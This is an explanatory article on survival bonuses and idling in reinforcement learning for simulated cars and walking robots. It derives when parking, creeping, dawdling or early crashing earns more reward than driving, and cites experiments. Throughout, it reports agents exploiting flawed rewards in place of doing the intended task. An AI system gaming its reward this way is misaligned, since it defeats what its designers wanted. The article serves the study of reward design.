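# Survival bonuses and idling policies in driving reinforcement learning

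## How a driving agent is rewarded and how its episodes end

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program receives a number, called a reward, after each action and learns to act in ways that increase the total. Researchers who use this method to train software to drive simulated cars must decide what to reward. Suppose the car gets 1 point for every time step until it crashes, and nothing else. A good driver would score well under this rule, but so would a parked car, which gets its point at every step until the run ends. A car that pulls out into traffic will sooner or later hit something and stop earning points, at least while the program still drives badly, so with enough training the program learns to stay parked.

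A *survival bonus*, or alive bonus, is a positive reward for every time step in which the run has not ended in failure. The parked car is *idling*, which means standing still or nearly still when the road allows driving. Its program has found the behaviour that earns the most reward under the rules its designers wrote.

### Policy, reward, return and discount factor

The *agent* is the program that drives. At each time step it receives a description of its situation, called the *state*, and picks an action such as a steering angle and a throttle setting. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) define a policy in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* as a map from each state to a probability distribution over actions. "Never touch the accelerator" is a complete policy because it applies in every state, while "brake when the car ahead is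 closer than 20 metres" is only part of one because it covers only some states.

The *reward* is the number the agent receives for a single step. In the default settings of MetaDrive, an open-source driving simulator, the agent receives 1 point per unit of distance along its lane towards the destination, plus up to 0.1 per step for speed. According to MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, the reward for the last step of an episode is instead 10 points for arriving, or minus 5 for crashing or leaving the road.

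The agent learns to maximise its *return*, the sum of its rewards over a whole run. Ignoring the small speed term, a MetaDrive car that covers 200 units and reaches its destination has a return of about 210. A car that covers 50 units and then hits another vehicle has a return of about 45, and one that never moves has a return of 0.

Most learning algorithms also give less weight to later rewards. The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each further step of delay, so the return becomes r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. Even a γ slightly below 1 has a large effect over a drive. With γ = 0.99 and ten time steps per second, an arrival reward of 10 points that is one minute (600 steps) away is worth about 0.02 points now, while a point for surviving the next step is worth almost a full point.

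### Four ways for an episode to end

An *episode* is one run, from when the simulator places the car on the road to when it resets. Knox and colleagues note that reinforcement learning for driving normally splits the task into episodes. An episode usually ends when the car crashes, leaves the road or arrives, or when a time limit expires. In *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025), an episode ends when the car comes within 2 metres of its goal or collides with anything, or after 600 seconds. *SceneFactory* (2026), a simulator for many cars at once, stops a car when it reaches its goal, collides or enters a forbidden lane, and otherwise after 50 seconds.

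Some driving environments let the episode continue after a crash. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), a car loses 0.75 points each time it collides or leaves the road, but it keeps driving. It is removed from the scene only when it reaches its destination, which earns 1 point. MetaDrive has a variant for safety research in which the episode also continues after a crash, because frequent endings in a very dangerous environment would make training too hard. In these set-ups, a crash brings a penalty but doesn't stop the agent from collecting later rewards, so a survival bonus loses much of its effect.

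*Termination* is an end of the episode after which the learner counts no further reward. When a crash terminates an episode, the learner assigns zero value to everything after it, regardless of the reward the car could have earned on the rest of the road.

*Truncation* ends an episode at a time limit, but the learning algorithm still credits the agent with an estimate of the reward it would have collected if the episode had continued. If a car is on a clear road when time runs out, its return therefore still includes the reward expected from driving on.

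These definitions follow the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, which announced that Gymnasium, a widely used software interface between agents and simulated environments, was splitting its single "done" signal into termination and truncation. The maintainers had found that most users treated the two kinds of ending as identical. MetaDrive flags its step limit as truncation by default, but a setting lets users count it as termination too, and that choice affects how much a time limit discourages idling.

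### What happens when every reward rises by the same amount

Giving the agent 1 point per step adds a constant to every reward. The effect depends on whether the agent's actions can change the length of the episode.

Adding a constant c to every reward does not change which policy is best if the task never ends. It raises every policy's return by c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With c = 1 and γ = 0.99, the return rises by 100 whether the car drives carefully, drives recklessly or stays parked. The best policy also stays the same when every episode has the same fixed length, because every policy then receives the constant the same number of times.

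When the agent's own actions decide how long the episode lasts, the argument breaks down. An episode of T steps gains c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), or simply cT without discounting, and T now differs from one policy to the next. Imagine a road that takes 10 steps to drive. Arrival pays 20 points, a crash costs 10, every other reward is zero, and the clock stops the episode after 100 steps. Without discounting, the returns are:

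| Constant added to every step | Drive to the goal | Park until time runs out | Crash on the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | −10 |
| +1 | 30 | 100 | −9 |
| −5 | −30 | −500 | −15 |

Driving earns the most reward in the top line, parking earns the most in the middle line, and crashing immediately earns the most in the bottom line. The road, the arrival reward and the crash penalty are the same in all three.

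Adding a constant to the reward at every step can change the ranking of policies because the steps after an episode ends still count as zero. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) makes those zeros explicit. It proposes adding a final state that the agent never leaves and that gives a reward of 0 forever, which turns a task of varying length into one that never ends. Each further step is therefore better than being finished if its reward is positive, and worse if its reward is negative. Adding the constant to the zeros as well would restore the original ranking.

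A constant per-step reward can also enter without anyone choosing it. Some researchers learn the reward by asking people to pick the better of two short clips of behaviour. The clips usually have equal length, so a constant adds the same amount to both and cannot be detected from the comparison. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proved that the usual model, which explains people's choices by each clip's summed reward, is not guaranteed to recover a reward with the correct optimal policies when episodes from the same starting point can differ in length.

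The constant added to rewards in highway-env, a small simulator of motorway traffic, is deliberate. Farama Foundation's *Rewards*, a page of the simulator's documentation, justifies rescaling all rewards to lie between 0 and 1 because shifting and scaling them doesn't change the best policy. The page also rules out negative rewards because they may encourage the agent to crash early to end the episode. This second reason implies an exception to the first, since shifting rewards can change the best policy when the agent can end the episode early, as it can in highway-env by crashing.

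Adding a constant to every reward can change which of two cars earns more, as the default settings show. Farama Foundation's *Highway* lists a crash at −1, full speed at up to 0.4 per step and the rightmost lane at up to 0.1, with 40 steps of one second each. The code then adds 1 to each reward and divides by 1.5, which puts rewards between 0 and 1. Suppose a slow car stays in the left lane at 20 metres per second or less for all 40 steps, while a fast car earns the full 0.5 for 19 steps and crashes on the 20th, and assume the crash step is worth −1. On the original scale, the slow car earns 0 and the fast one 8.5. After rescaling, the slow car earns about 0.67 per step, or 26.7 in all, and the fast one earns 19. The added 1 causes this reversal, because dividing every reward by 1.5 cannot change the order. Most people would call the new order an improvement because it ranks a crash below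 slow driving, but the rescaling also gives the slow car two-thirds of the maximum reward for doing little more than avoiding a crash.

The opposite shift can cause a different problem. 7174andy's *reward redesign* describes a project in which every reward was zero or negative, averaging about −0.5 per step. A full episode of 5,000 steps came to about −2,500, while a collision subtracted only 1 point. Crashing at step 100 avoided about 2,400 points in penalties, and the agent learned to collide early. These are one developer's notes and serve only as an illustration, but the arithmetic matches the bottom row of the table.

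### The four payments, and why designers pay for survival

Driving rewards combine many terms, and four of them matter most for idling. A *crash penalty* is a one-off negative reward for a collision. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the simplest version, a fixed negative number if the car collides and zero otherwise. They note that its size is hard to interpret on its own because it depends so heavily on the other rewards. In published work, the penalty's size relative to the reward for arriving varies considerably. In *SceneFactory*, the car gains 45 points for arriving and loses 6 for a collision, so one arrival offsets seven and a half collisions. One arrival offsets two collisions in MetaDrive and one and a third in the self-play study.

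A *step cost* is a negative reward at every time step, meant to make the agent hurry. A *progress reward* is given for distance covered along the route or for speed towards the goal. Abouelazm and colleagues warn that rewarding distance or speed in any direction also rewards a car for driving away from its destination, so they prefer to reward distance along the road that leads there.

The last reward term is the survival bonus, a small positive reward for each time step without a collision. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the CARLA driving simulator, lists it as a collision-free-driving bonus. The total bonus depends on how many time steps an episode has. At one point per step, an agent would earn 1,500 points over a full 50-second episode of *SceneFactory*, which runs at 30 steps per second, but only 40 over a full 40-second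 episode of highway-env, which runs at one step per second. Knox and colleagues treat a missing time-step duration as a warning sign in a published reward design, along with missing termination conditions and a missing discount factor.

Designers reward survival, even though a parked car can collect the bonus, mainly because an untrained agent needs some signal before it can reach any goal. Much of the value of a drive comes at its end, as Knox and colleagues observe, and over minutes or hours of driving it becomes hard to work out which actions deserve the credit. An agent that starts by steering at random has a worse problem because it never arrives. If only arrival is rewarded, its first thousand episodes may all score zero, leaving it no basis for preferring one to another. With a survival bonus, an episode that lasts 40 steps before a crash scores higher than one that lasts 25, so the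 agent becomes more likely to repeat the steering that kept the car on the road longer.

Survival bonuses are well established in training simulated walking figures, where they have experimental support. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) trained a two-legged figure with different survival bonuses, then tested every policy without the bonus so that the scores were comparable. The figure trained with the default bonus of 1 did far better than the one trained with 0, which failed to discover even a basic walking gait.

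That result applies only partly to cars. A walking figure falls over if it does nothing, so it has to learn some balance before it can collect much of the bonus. The bonus still helps a moving car stay on the road, but a stationary car is already safe and receives the full bonus from the first episode.

A second reason for a survival bonus is to offset the penalties in the reward. Many designs penalize the agent for jerky movement, straying from the lane or using energy, and if those penalties outweigh the rewards, the agent does best by ending the episode quickly. *HuMBLE* (2026), a system for training legged robots, grants a constant survival reward at each step both to discourage early endings and to keep the total reward positive. Such a bonus prevents the early crash in the bottom row of the table, but too large a bonus produces the parked car in the middle row.

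Whether a survival bonus suits a task depends partly on the kind of task. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) distinguishes survival-based tasks, in which the agent earns reward by staying in good states until it enters a bad one, from task-based ones, in which it earns reward by completing something and may be penalized for every step. Keeping a car in its lane on an endless road is survival-based, while driving to an address is task-based. A designer who adds a survival bonus to the address task rewards the agent partly as if the task were survival-based.

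Abouelazm and colleagues note that a vehicle's risk rises as soon as it starts moving, but it cannot reach its goal without moving, so the agent must be rewarded for moving. How large that reward must be depends on the chance of a crash at each step, the size of the survival bonus, and the number of steps for which a parked car could keep collecting the bonus.

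## When standing still earns more than driving

A small model shows how large the reward for moving has to be. Let b be the survival bonus per step, g the progress reward per step, h the chance per step that a moving car crashes, C the crash penalty and d the discount factor (γ in the previous section). A crash ends the episode, and a parked car never crashes. The road has no end, and the episode has no time limit.

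### The break-even condition

A parked car collects b at every step forever. As with the constant c earlier, its return is b/(1 − d).

Call the value of driving V. In its first step a moving car collects the bonus and the progress reward and loses C with probability h, so it earns b + g − hC on average. With probability 1 − h it is still on the road one step later, with the same prospects as before, worth V again but discounted by d. With probability h the episode is over and nothing follows. This gives

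V = (b + g − hC) + d(1 − h)V,

and solving for V gives

V = (b + g − hC)/(1 − d(1 − h)).

Crash risk enters the denominator the same way discounting does. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) notes that a discount factor can be read as the probability of staying alive for another step, and the moving car has the product of two such factors, d and 1 − h. A single fixed discount factor could not capture this, because only the moving car can crash. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) warns that a constant γ may misrepresent random endings when they depend on the agent's actions, as they do here.

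Parking earns more when b/(1 − d) exceeds V. Multiplying both sides by 1 − d(1 − h), which is the same as (1 − d) + dh, turns that condition into

b + hdb/(1 − d) > b + g − hC.

The b on each side cancels, and parking wins when

g < h(C + db/(1 − d)).

Suppose the survival bonus is 1 per step, the chance of a crash is 1 in 100 per step, and crashes carry no penalty. With d = 0.99, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.99/0.01 = 0.99, so the progress reward per step has to be almost as large as the survival bonus. With d = 0.999, it is 0.01 × 0.999/0.001 = 9.99, so the progress reward has to be about ten times the bonus. The table adds an agent with a lower d and shows the value of driving when the progress reward is 0.5 per step.

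| Discount factor | Value of parking | Value of driving with g = 0.5 | Break-even g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 13.8 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 75.4 | 0.99 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 136.5 | 9.99 |

The car should drive in the top row and park in the other two because the agent weights later steps differently. The car, road and reward are the same in all three rows.

An agent with a 1 in 100 chance of crashing at each step is still a beginner. At ten steps per second, it crashes about every ten seconds. An agent that crashes once in 10,000 steps needs a progress reward of only 0.0099 per step for driving to match parking at d = 0.99. A bonus that makes parking the better choice early in training may therefore be harmless to an agent that already drives well.

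### The bonus as an implied crash penalty

The bonus appears in the break-even condition only inside the bracket, where it is added to C. A survival bonus of b therefore has the same effect on the choice between parking and driving as an extra crash penalty of db/(1 − d). This penalty is the sum of the future bonuses lost by crashing, discounted to the moment of the crash. With b = 1, it is 99 points when d = 0.99 and 999 points when d = 0.999.

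The equivalence also covers the choice between different ways of driving. The value of driving can be rearranged as

V = b/(1 − d) + [g − h(C + db/(1 − d))]/(1 − d(1 − h)).

The first term is a constant that every policy receives, even one that never moves the car. The second is the value of driving with no bonus and a crash penalty of C + db/(1 − d). Replacing the bonus with this larger penalty therefore doesn't change how any two driving styles compare.

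A more general argument, based on *potential-based reward shaping*, gives the same number without assuming a constant crash risk. The designer assigns a number Φ, called the potential, to every state, and the agent receives an extra reward of dΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) at each step. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that adding this reward doesn't change which policies are best. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a standard way to keep this guarantee in an episodic task is to set the potential to zero in every state that ends the episode. This also works for tasks that can end in several ways and at different times, according to *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024).

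Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that adding a constant to every reward is the same as shaping with a constant potential, except on moves into terminal states. For a bonus of b, the potential is −b/(1 − d), so the shaping reward on an ordinary step is −db/(1 − d) + b/(1 − d) = b. On the step that ends the episode, the next potential is zero, so harmless shaping would give b/(1 − d), but a real survival bonus gives only b. The difference is b/(1 − d) − b = db/(1 − d), the same implied penalty as before.

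A survival bonus in effect penalizes the agent for reaching its destination, because the agent loses future bonuses whenever an episode ends, including on arrival.

One way to remove the implied penalty for ending an episode is to keep giving rewards afterwards. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) does this in *adversarial imitation learning*, where a second program learns to tell an expert's behaviour from the agent's and rewards the agent for resembling the expert. The method replaces the zero rewards that normally follow an episode with a repeated reward r, which adds γr/(1 − γ) to the value of the last step. Setting r equal to the survival bonus would cancel the implied penalty exactly, though the method learns r from demonstrations.

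The penalty grows quickly as d approaches 1. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) argues that long-lived engineering systems call for discount factors extremely close to 1, and gives the example of a process sampled once an hour with a 70% chance of lasting 20 years. This works out to a discount factor of about 0.999998, at which a bonus of 1 point per step would imply a penalty of roughly 490,000 points.

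Two recent robotics experiments show that ending an episode can act as a penalty even when the ending carries no negative reward. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) ended the episode whenever a human expert stopped the robot because it was about to go wrong, and set the reward for these interventions to zero. The robot still learned to avoid being stopped above all else, and its success rate collapsed because it no longer stayed close to its initial behaviour. The method now treats each stop as a truncation instead.

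The other experiment measured how large the effect is in driving. In *ReBound*, Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026) trained tenth-scale cars to drive fast around a track. The reward was the car's speed minus a wall-collision penalty that increased with impact speed. After a collision, a separate controller moved the car clear and driving resumed. Most learning methods would still treat the collision as a termination and ignore the value of the driving that followed. Honda and colleagues call this lost value a "hidden collision penalty".

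They calculated returns both ways from the same simulated drives, with a discount factor of 0.99. Just before impact, the return fell almost to zero when a collision ended the count, but by only about a third when the count continued through the recovery. Recovery took 38 steps on average, and 0.99³⁸ is 0.68, so the delay alone should reduce the return by about a third.

That reward had no survival bonus. The agent earned a positive reward for speed at nearly every step, so a crash meant losing the reward it would have earned by driving on. This loss makes the agent drive more carefully without rewarding a stationary car, whereas a survival bonus rewards a car even when it is parked.

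### Creeping

A survival bonus can also favour *creeping*, which means driving far below the safe and lawful speed, if the agent controls its speed and crashes less often when it drives slowly.

Suppose progress pays 0.1v per step at a speed of v metres per second, and the crash chance per step is 0.0001v². Doubling the speed then doubles the progress reward and quadruples the risk. With b = 1, C = 0 and d = 0.99, the value of driving at speed v is

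V(v) = (1 + 0.1v)/(0.01 + 0.000099v²).

At the best speed the slope of this curve is zero, which requires

0.1(0.01 + 0.000099v²) = (1 + 0.1v)(0.000198v).

Multiplying out, collecting terms and dividing by 0.0000099 leaves

v² + 20v − 101.01 = 0,

whose positive solution is v = −10 + √201.01, or about 4.2 m/s.

Without the bonus, the 1 disappears from the top of the fraction and the value becomes 0.1v/(0.01 + 0.000099v²). The same steps give v² = 101.01, so the best speed is about 10 m/s, or 36 km/h. The bonus lowers the best speed to about 15 km/h.

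Larger bonuses reduce the speed further:

| Bonus per step | Best speed (m/s) | Average steps between crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.1 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 9.1 | 121 |
| 1 | 4.2 | 573 |
| 5 | 1.0 | about 10,000 |

With a bonus of 1, parking earns 100 points, driving at 10 m/s earns 100.5 and driving at 4.2 m/s earns 120.9. The agent does better by moving than by parking, but only slightly better at 10 m/s, which would be the best speed without the bonus.

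The slower car does crash less, and a designer who wanted a 99-point crash penalty would also choose 4.2 m/s, since by the equivalence above a reward with that penalty and no bonus has the same best speed. But a designer who writes "1 point per step" may not realise that this amounts to a 99-point penalty, or that changing the discount factor changes the penalty. At d = 0.999, with everything else the same, the best speed with the bonus is about 0.5 m/s, slower than walking pace. Without the bonus it is 3.2 m/s, because a higher discount factor also gives more weight to the future progress that a crash would take away.

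In this example the car never stops, because at very low speeds the risk, which is proportional to v², is tiny compared with the progress reward, which is proportional to v. Stopping becomes the best choice if risk is instead proportional to v and high enough. With h = 0.002v, each extra metre per second earns 0.1 points but adds an expected implied penalty of 0.002 × 99 = 0.198, so every speed above zero is worse than stopping.

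Rewarding a car only while it is moving does not remove the incentive to creep. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mentions an early reward for every second at a positive speed, which taught the agent to avoid collisions but made it too conservative. Any speed above zero earned the full reward, so this reward gave the agent no reason to go faster.

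### Dawdling

Even when driving carries no risk, a car can earn less reward by arriving than by delaying, because arrival ends the episode and its per-step reward. *Dawdling* means putting off arrival for this reason.

Suppose a car can reach its goal at step N and earn a goal reward of G, or wait until a time limit stops the episode at step T. Without discounting, going straight to the goal earns bN + G, while waiting earns bT. Waiting wins when

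G < b(T − N).

Suppose the car gets a bonus of 1 point per step, the journey takes 200 steps and the episode limit is 1,000 steps. Unless the reward for arriving is at least 800 points, the car scores higher by never arriving. If the reward for arriving is 100 points, a safe 200-step journey earns 300 points in total, while waiting until the limit earns 1,000.

A goal reward above 800 makes arriving promptly better than never arriving, but it does not make the car hurry. With no discounting and any positive bonus, a car that can time its arrival earns the most by waiting near the goal and arriving on the last permitted step, however large G is. It then earns bT + G, which is 1,100 in the example with a 100-point goal.

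Discounting gives the car a reason to hurry. If the car is one step from its goal and collects the bonus on its final step too, arriving now is worth b + G. Waiting for one step and then arriving is worth b + d(b + G). Waiting wins when dB exceeds (1 − d)G, where B stands for the bonus b, or equivalently when

G < db/(1 − d).

If standing still earns more than driving at one step, it also does at the next, so with no time limit the car waits forever. The threshold is 99 points for b = 1 and d = 0.99. This equals the implied crash penalty because the car loses the same future bonuses however the episode ends.

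An agent can also have reason to delay finishing even when this lowers its reward per step. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* gives an example in which an agent receives a reward of R for each correct step along an expert's route to the goal. The agent can follow the route until one step before the goal, then alternate forever between a wasted move that earns nothing and a correct move that earns R. Finishing earns one more R immediately. Looping earns R on every second step, starting one step later, which is worth γR/(1 − γ²) with discount factor γ. Looping is at least as good when γ ≥ 1 − γ², or approximately γ ≥ 0.618. Discount factors in practice are usually far above that, so looping usually gives the higher return.

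Kostrikov and colleagues work through a case in which the last step has the largest reward. The expert takes one step for a reward of about 0.3, then enters the goal for about 0.477, which gives a discounted return of about 0.77 with γ = 0.99. An agent that takes the first step, steps back for no reward, repeats the first step and then finishes gets about 1.06. The direct route would have the higher return only if the first step's reward were less than about 0.01. Kostrikov and colleagues also note that where actions are continuous, small movements can have the same effect as loops. In a car, this would look like creeping up to the destination.

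### Best policy or local optimum

"The agent learned to stand still because of the survival bonus" can mean two things. Standing still may be the *best policy* under the reward, so that no other behaviour would earn more, or it may be a *local optimum*, which no small change improves although a quite different policy earns more. *Learning to Locomote* includes both ideas. It says that survival bonuses can leave some algorithms stuck in a local minimum, and that an algorithm exploits a bonus that is too large and neglects the other rewards.

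Suppose the survival bonus b is 1 per step, the crash penalty C is 0, the discount factor d is 0.99, and progress earns another 0.5 per step. Parking then has a discounted return of 100. A skilled driver who crashes once in 1,000 steps earns 1.5/0.01099, or about 136, so driving is the best policy. A beginner who crashes once in 20 steps earns only about 25 by driving. By the break-even formula, driving beats parking when the chance of a crash on each step is below 0.5/99, or about one crash in 198 steps.

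A learner that starts at the beginner's skill level therefore increases its return by braking. It brakes more, gets less driving practice and settles at a local optimum, never becoming skilled enough for driving to yield more than parking. If the progress reward were 0.05 per step instead, even the skilled driver's return would be about 95.5, less than the parked car's, and more training would make the agent park more reliably.

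Knox and colleagues describe the same trap for large crash penalties. An algorithm can correctly learn that its current driving is not safe enough and get stuck in what they call a "conservative local optimum of not moving". They suggest starting from a good enough policy, or starting with a small weight on collisions and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. A survival bonus acts as a crash penalty, so both suggestions should apply to it too. Neither would help if parking is still the best policy at the final collision weight or bonus.

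Raising the discount factor gradually could have a similar effect. Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes*, suggest that training may benefit from a planning horizon that starts short and grows, and cite a system that played the video game Dota 2 and did this by increasing the discount factor. In the driving example, lowering d from 0.99 to 0.9 cuts the implied penalty from 99 to 9. The beginner's driving is then worth 10.3 and parking 10, so the beginner has a small incentive to keep practising. This calculation from the model doesn't show whether a real learner would improve fast enough as d rose.

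Hämäläinen and colleagues also show a local optimum in a task simple enough to plot every policy on one graph. A motor must balance a pendulum upright, with penalties for leaning and for effort. The policy has one adjustable number, which sets how strongly the motor responds to the angle. The total penalty is lowest when this number is near −0.1, but it has a second low point near zero, where the motor does nothing and the pendulum hangs down. A method that improves the policy in small steps can settle there. Raising the effort penalty brings the two low points closer in value and makes the wrong one more attractive.

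Ending the episode when the pendulum tips too far removes that false optimum, because the agent can no longer reach the hanging position. If the rewards are all negative, though, this creates another local optimum, in which the agent ends the episode early to avoid further penalties. A survival bonus can remove this second optimum. In driving, however, the bonus can create a local optimum, because a parked car keeps receiving it, unlike a pendulum that has tipped too far.

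An agent can also stop when there is no survival bonus and driving would earn far more. On one simulated course, Honda and colleagues tested a controller that plans one second ahead and does no learning. It stopped in front of walls and had an average return of 7.6, compared with 139.7 for their best learned driver under the same reward. They attribute its failures to its inaccurate model of sliding and to its short planning horizon, which left it prone to local optima.

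A strong incentive for caution does not guarantee a cautious driver either. On the same course, the learner that treated collisions as final crashed in 70% of test runs, while the paper's method, which also valued the driving after recovery, crashed in 3%. The first learner's estimates smoothed over the steep fall in value just before a collision, so it never responded properly to the hidden penalty. The paper's method also subtracted the average reward to stabilize learning, and it crashed in half the runs without that step. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of how collisions are counted, but it does show that training can produce a policy far from the best one under the reward.

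### When the assumptions fail

The model assumes that the car earns nothing more after a crash. If the car can resume after k steps without reward, it loses only k bonuses, and the implied penalty falls to db(1 − dᵏ)/(1 − d). With b = 1, d = 0.99 and the 38-step recovery from the tenth-scale cars, the penalty is about 31 instead of 99. If the car continues at once, the implied penalty is zero and only C discourages a crash.

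Simulators differ in whether a crash ends a car's episode, and sometimes the rule varies between cars in the same training run. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), each car gets a random collision penalty weight between 0 and 1, and hitting another vehicle ends the episode only for cars with a weight of at least 0.5. A survival bonus would therefore make about half the cars more cautious, while only the collision penalty would discourage the rest from crashing. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), a car that crashes stops where it is but continues to receive observations. If a survival bonus were added and halted cars also received it, a car that crashed would stop making progress but keep collecting the full bonus.

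A parked car may also be hit. Let q be its chance of being hit at each step. With no crash penalty its value falls from b/(1 − d) to b/(1 − d(1 − q)), and parking wins only when

g < bd(h − q)/(1 − d(1 − q)).

With b = 1, d = 0.99 and h = 0.01, a parked car that faces half the moving car's risk is worth about 67 points, compared with 100 if it faces no risk. The break-even progress reward drops from 0.99 to 0.33. If the parked car is hit as often as the moving one, any positive progress reward makes driving better. Stopping in a live traffic lane may therefore earn much less than stopping at the kerb, even with the same bonus.

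Constant risk is another simplification. Pulling out of a side road may be dangerous for a moment and safe afterwards. Suppose the chance of a crash is H on the first step and zero after that, with b = 1, g = 0.1, C = 0 and d = 0.99. Moving adds 10 points of progress over the whole drive if the agent doesn't crash. A crash on the first step loses 108.9 points of later bonus and progress, so waiting earns more when H exceeds 10/108.9, or about 9%. The agent should wait for a gap with or without a survival bonus, but the bonus makes it wait for a safer one, or forever if no gap is ever safe enough.

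A time limit reduces the implied penalty for crashing if the learner counts no rewards after the limit. A crash with n steps left then forfeits db(1 − dⁿ)/(1 − d) in bonuses, about 63 points for n = 100 in the standard example. If the learner treats the limit as a truncation, the penalty returns to 99.

Without a survival bonus (b = 0), the formula reduces to g < hC, so a large enough crash penalty can still make parking the best choice. In *DriveMind* (2025), a comparison reward of −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise led to near-zero speeds. Both g and b are zero under that reward, so any crash risk makes moving worse than parking.

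## Evidence from walking robots and imitation learning

The break-even model predicts that a learner will stand still if the survival bonus is large compared with the reward for moving. The clearest tests come from outside driving. Some use simulated walking figures, where designers can change the bonus without changing the rest of the task. Others come from imitation learning, where a positive reward at every step can arise by accident.

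### Humanoids that stood still for a thousand steps

Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, trained simulated walkers by random search. The method makes small random changes to the numbers that define a policy, runs one episode with those changes and one with the opposite changes, and shifts the policy towards whichever changes got more reward. Four of the standard benchmark walkers, including the human-shaped Humanoid, had a survival bonus.

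In Humanoid, the simulated robot gets 5 points for every step on which it has not fallen. If it only stands for 1,000 steps, it earns 5,000 points minus a small penalty for the effort of staying upright. It can pass 5,000 by toppling forward at the end. With the survival bonuses in place, the search found policies that made the robot stand still for 1,000 steps.

Mania and colleagues call these policies likely local optima, and their scores support that. They subtracted the bonus during training and restored it only to score the finished policies. Training then produced Humanoid policies that averaged more than 11,500 points. At most 5,000 of those points came from the bonus, so walking earned at least 6,500 more, and standing was far from the best policy. With the bonus in place during training, the search was unlikely to reach these walking policies, because early attempts at walking end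 in a fall, which forfeits the rest of the bonus.

Training without the bonus still led to other local optima. Across 100 random seeds, some figures hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl, but they all moved.

Mania and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's designers added the bonus to help algorithms that choose their actions partly at random, as many do. This randomness keeps a figure moving whether or not movement is rewarded. The policies in this study always gave the same action in the same state, so a figure that had found a stable stance could hold it.

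The bonus also made scores hard to interpret. Earlier studies had compared algorithms by how many episodes they needed to reach 2,500 or 5,280 points. A Humanoid can reach about 2,500 by standing for 500 steps, and 5,280 is only slightly more than it earns by standing for a whole episode. Mania and colleagues used a threshold of 6,000 instead.

### Bonuses of 0, 1 and 5

Two years later, *Learning to Locomote* tested bonuses of 0, 1 (the default) and 5, with ten training runs at each setting. With no bonus, its two-legged figure ended up falling forward. It did far better with a bonus of 1. With a bonus of 5, it learned to balance but never took a step.

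The discount factor was 0.99, so by the formula in the previous section a bonus of 1 implies a penalty of 99 points for falling, and a bonus of 5 implies 495. The reward for moving forward was the same for both bonuses. If a robot early in training falls once in every 50 steps when walking and never when standing still, walking has to earn about 2 points more per step than standing to be the better choice with a bonus of 1, and about 10 more with a bonus of 5.

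Whether a bonus is too large or too small therefore depends on the reward for moving and on how often the learner fails while practising. Three settings are too few to show where between 1 and 5 the figure stops walking. The paper also reports that it used a single learning algorithm on fairly simple figures, and that other algorithms may respond differently.

Another experiment in the paper is closer to driving a car. Normally the policy sets the turning force at each joint, and standing takes continual correction. Here the policy instead chooses a target angle for each joint and a separate controller supplies the force, so the figure can stand indefinitely by repeating one set of angles. Training got stuck more often with this method, which the paper attributes to how easily the figure could learn a static pose and collect the survival bonus. The researchers avoided this by starting episodes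 in more varied poses until the figure had a basic gait, then returning to the usual starting pose.

### Walking robots since 2025

Survival bonuses are still in use. *RuN* (2025), a system for training the Unitree G1 humanoid robot, lists a reward of 1 for each step the robot survives and a penalty of 200 when the episode terminates. If the discount factor were 0.99, termination would also forfeit future survival bonuses worth 99 points. *HuMBLE* keeps the same survival bonus when its robot switches from copying reference motions to following commands.

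A bonus can also fail because its definition of survival doesn't fit the robot. *PhySA* (2026) took reward code written for the simulated Humanoid, which counts as alive while its body is at least 1.1 metres above the ground, and applied it to the G1, which stands at 0.793 metres. The G1 could never qualify, so it lost 10 points at every step, even when it was standing properly. After the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.61 metres, the robot received the bonus 94.1% of the time, but it did not move more smoothly, as they had hoped, in a test with only three runs per setting. The paper concludes that the constants in reward code need to be recalibrated when the code is reused on a different robot.

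Standing still is also a familiar enough failure that automated tools check for it. *ROOT* (2026) uses a language model to propose reward functions for simulated bodies. It warns the model that a policy that survives with low forward speed is "alive but not moving", and instructs it to distinguish inactivity from useful limb movements that do not yet carry the body forward but may be worth building on.

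*Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) reports a legged robot that behaves much like a car stuck at a junction. When trained from scratch, the robot often stops short of the hardest obstacles, such as balance beams and stepping stones, because going on risks a fall. It can still collect a reward for staying upright after it halts, so that reward works partly as a survival bonus. The remedy was an extra reward for keeping forward speed within a band around the commanded speed. The band is wide enough for the robot to slow down for a climb without losing the reward.

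The opposite failure occurs when a design gives too little weight to staying upright. In *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a humanoid that had to reach a target lunged at it at full speed and fell on arrival. When the goal was instead to spend time at the target, the humanoid slowed down as it approached and kept its balance. Rewarding time only at the target encourages the humanoid to stay upright without encouraging it to wait elsewhere.

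### Imitation rewards that are always positive

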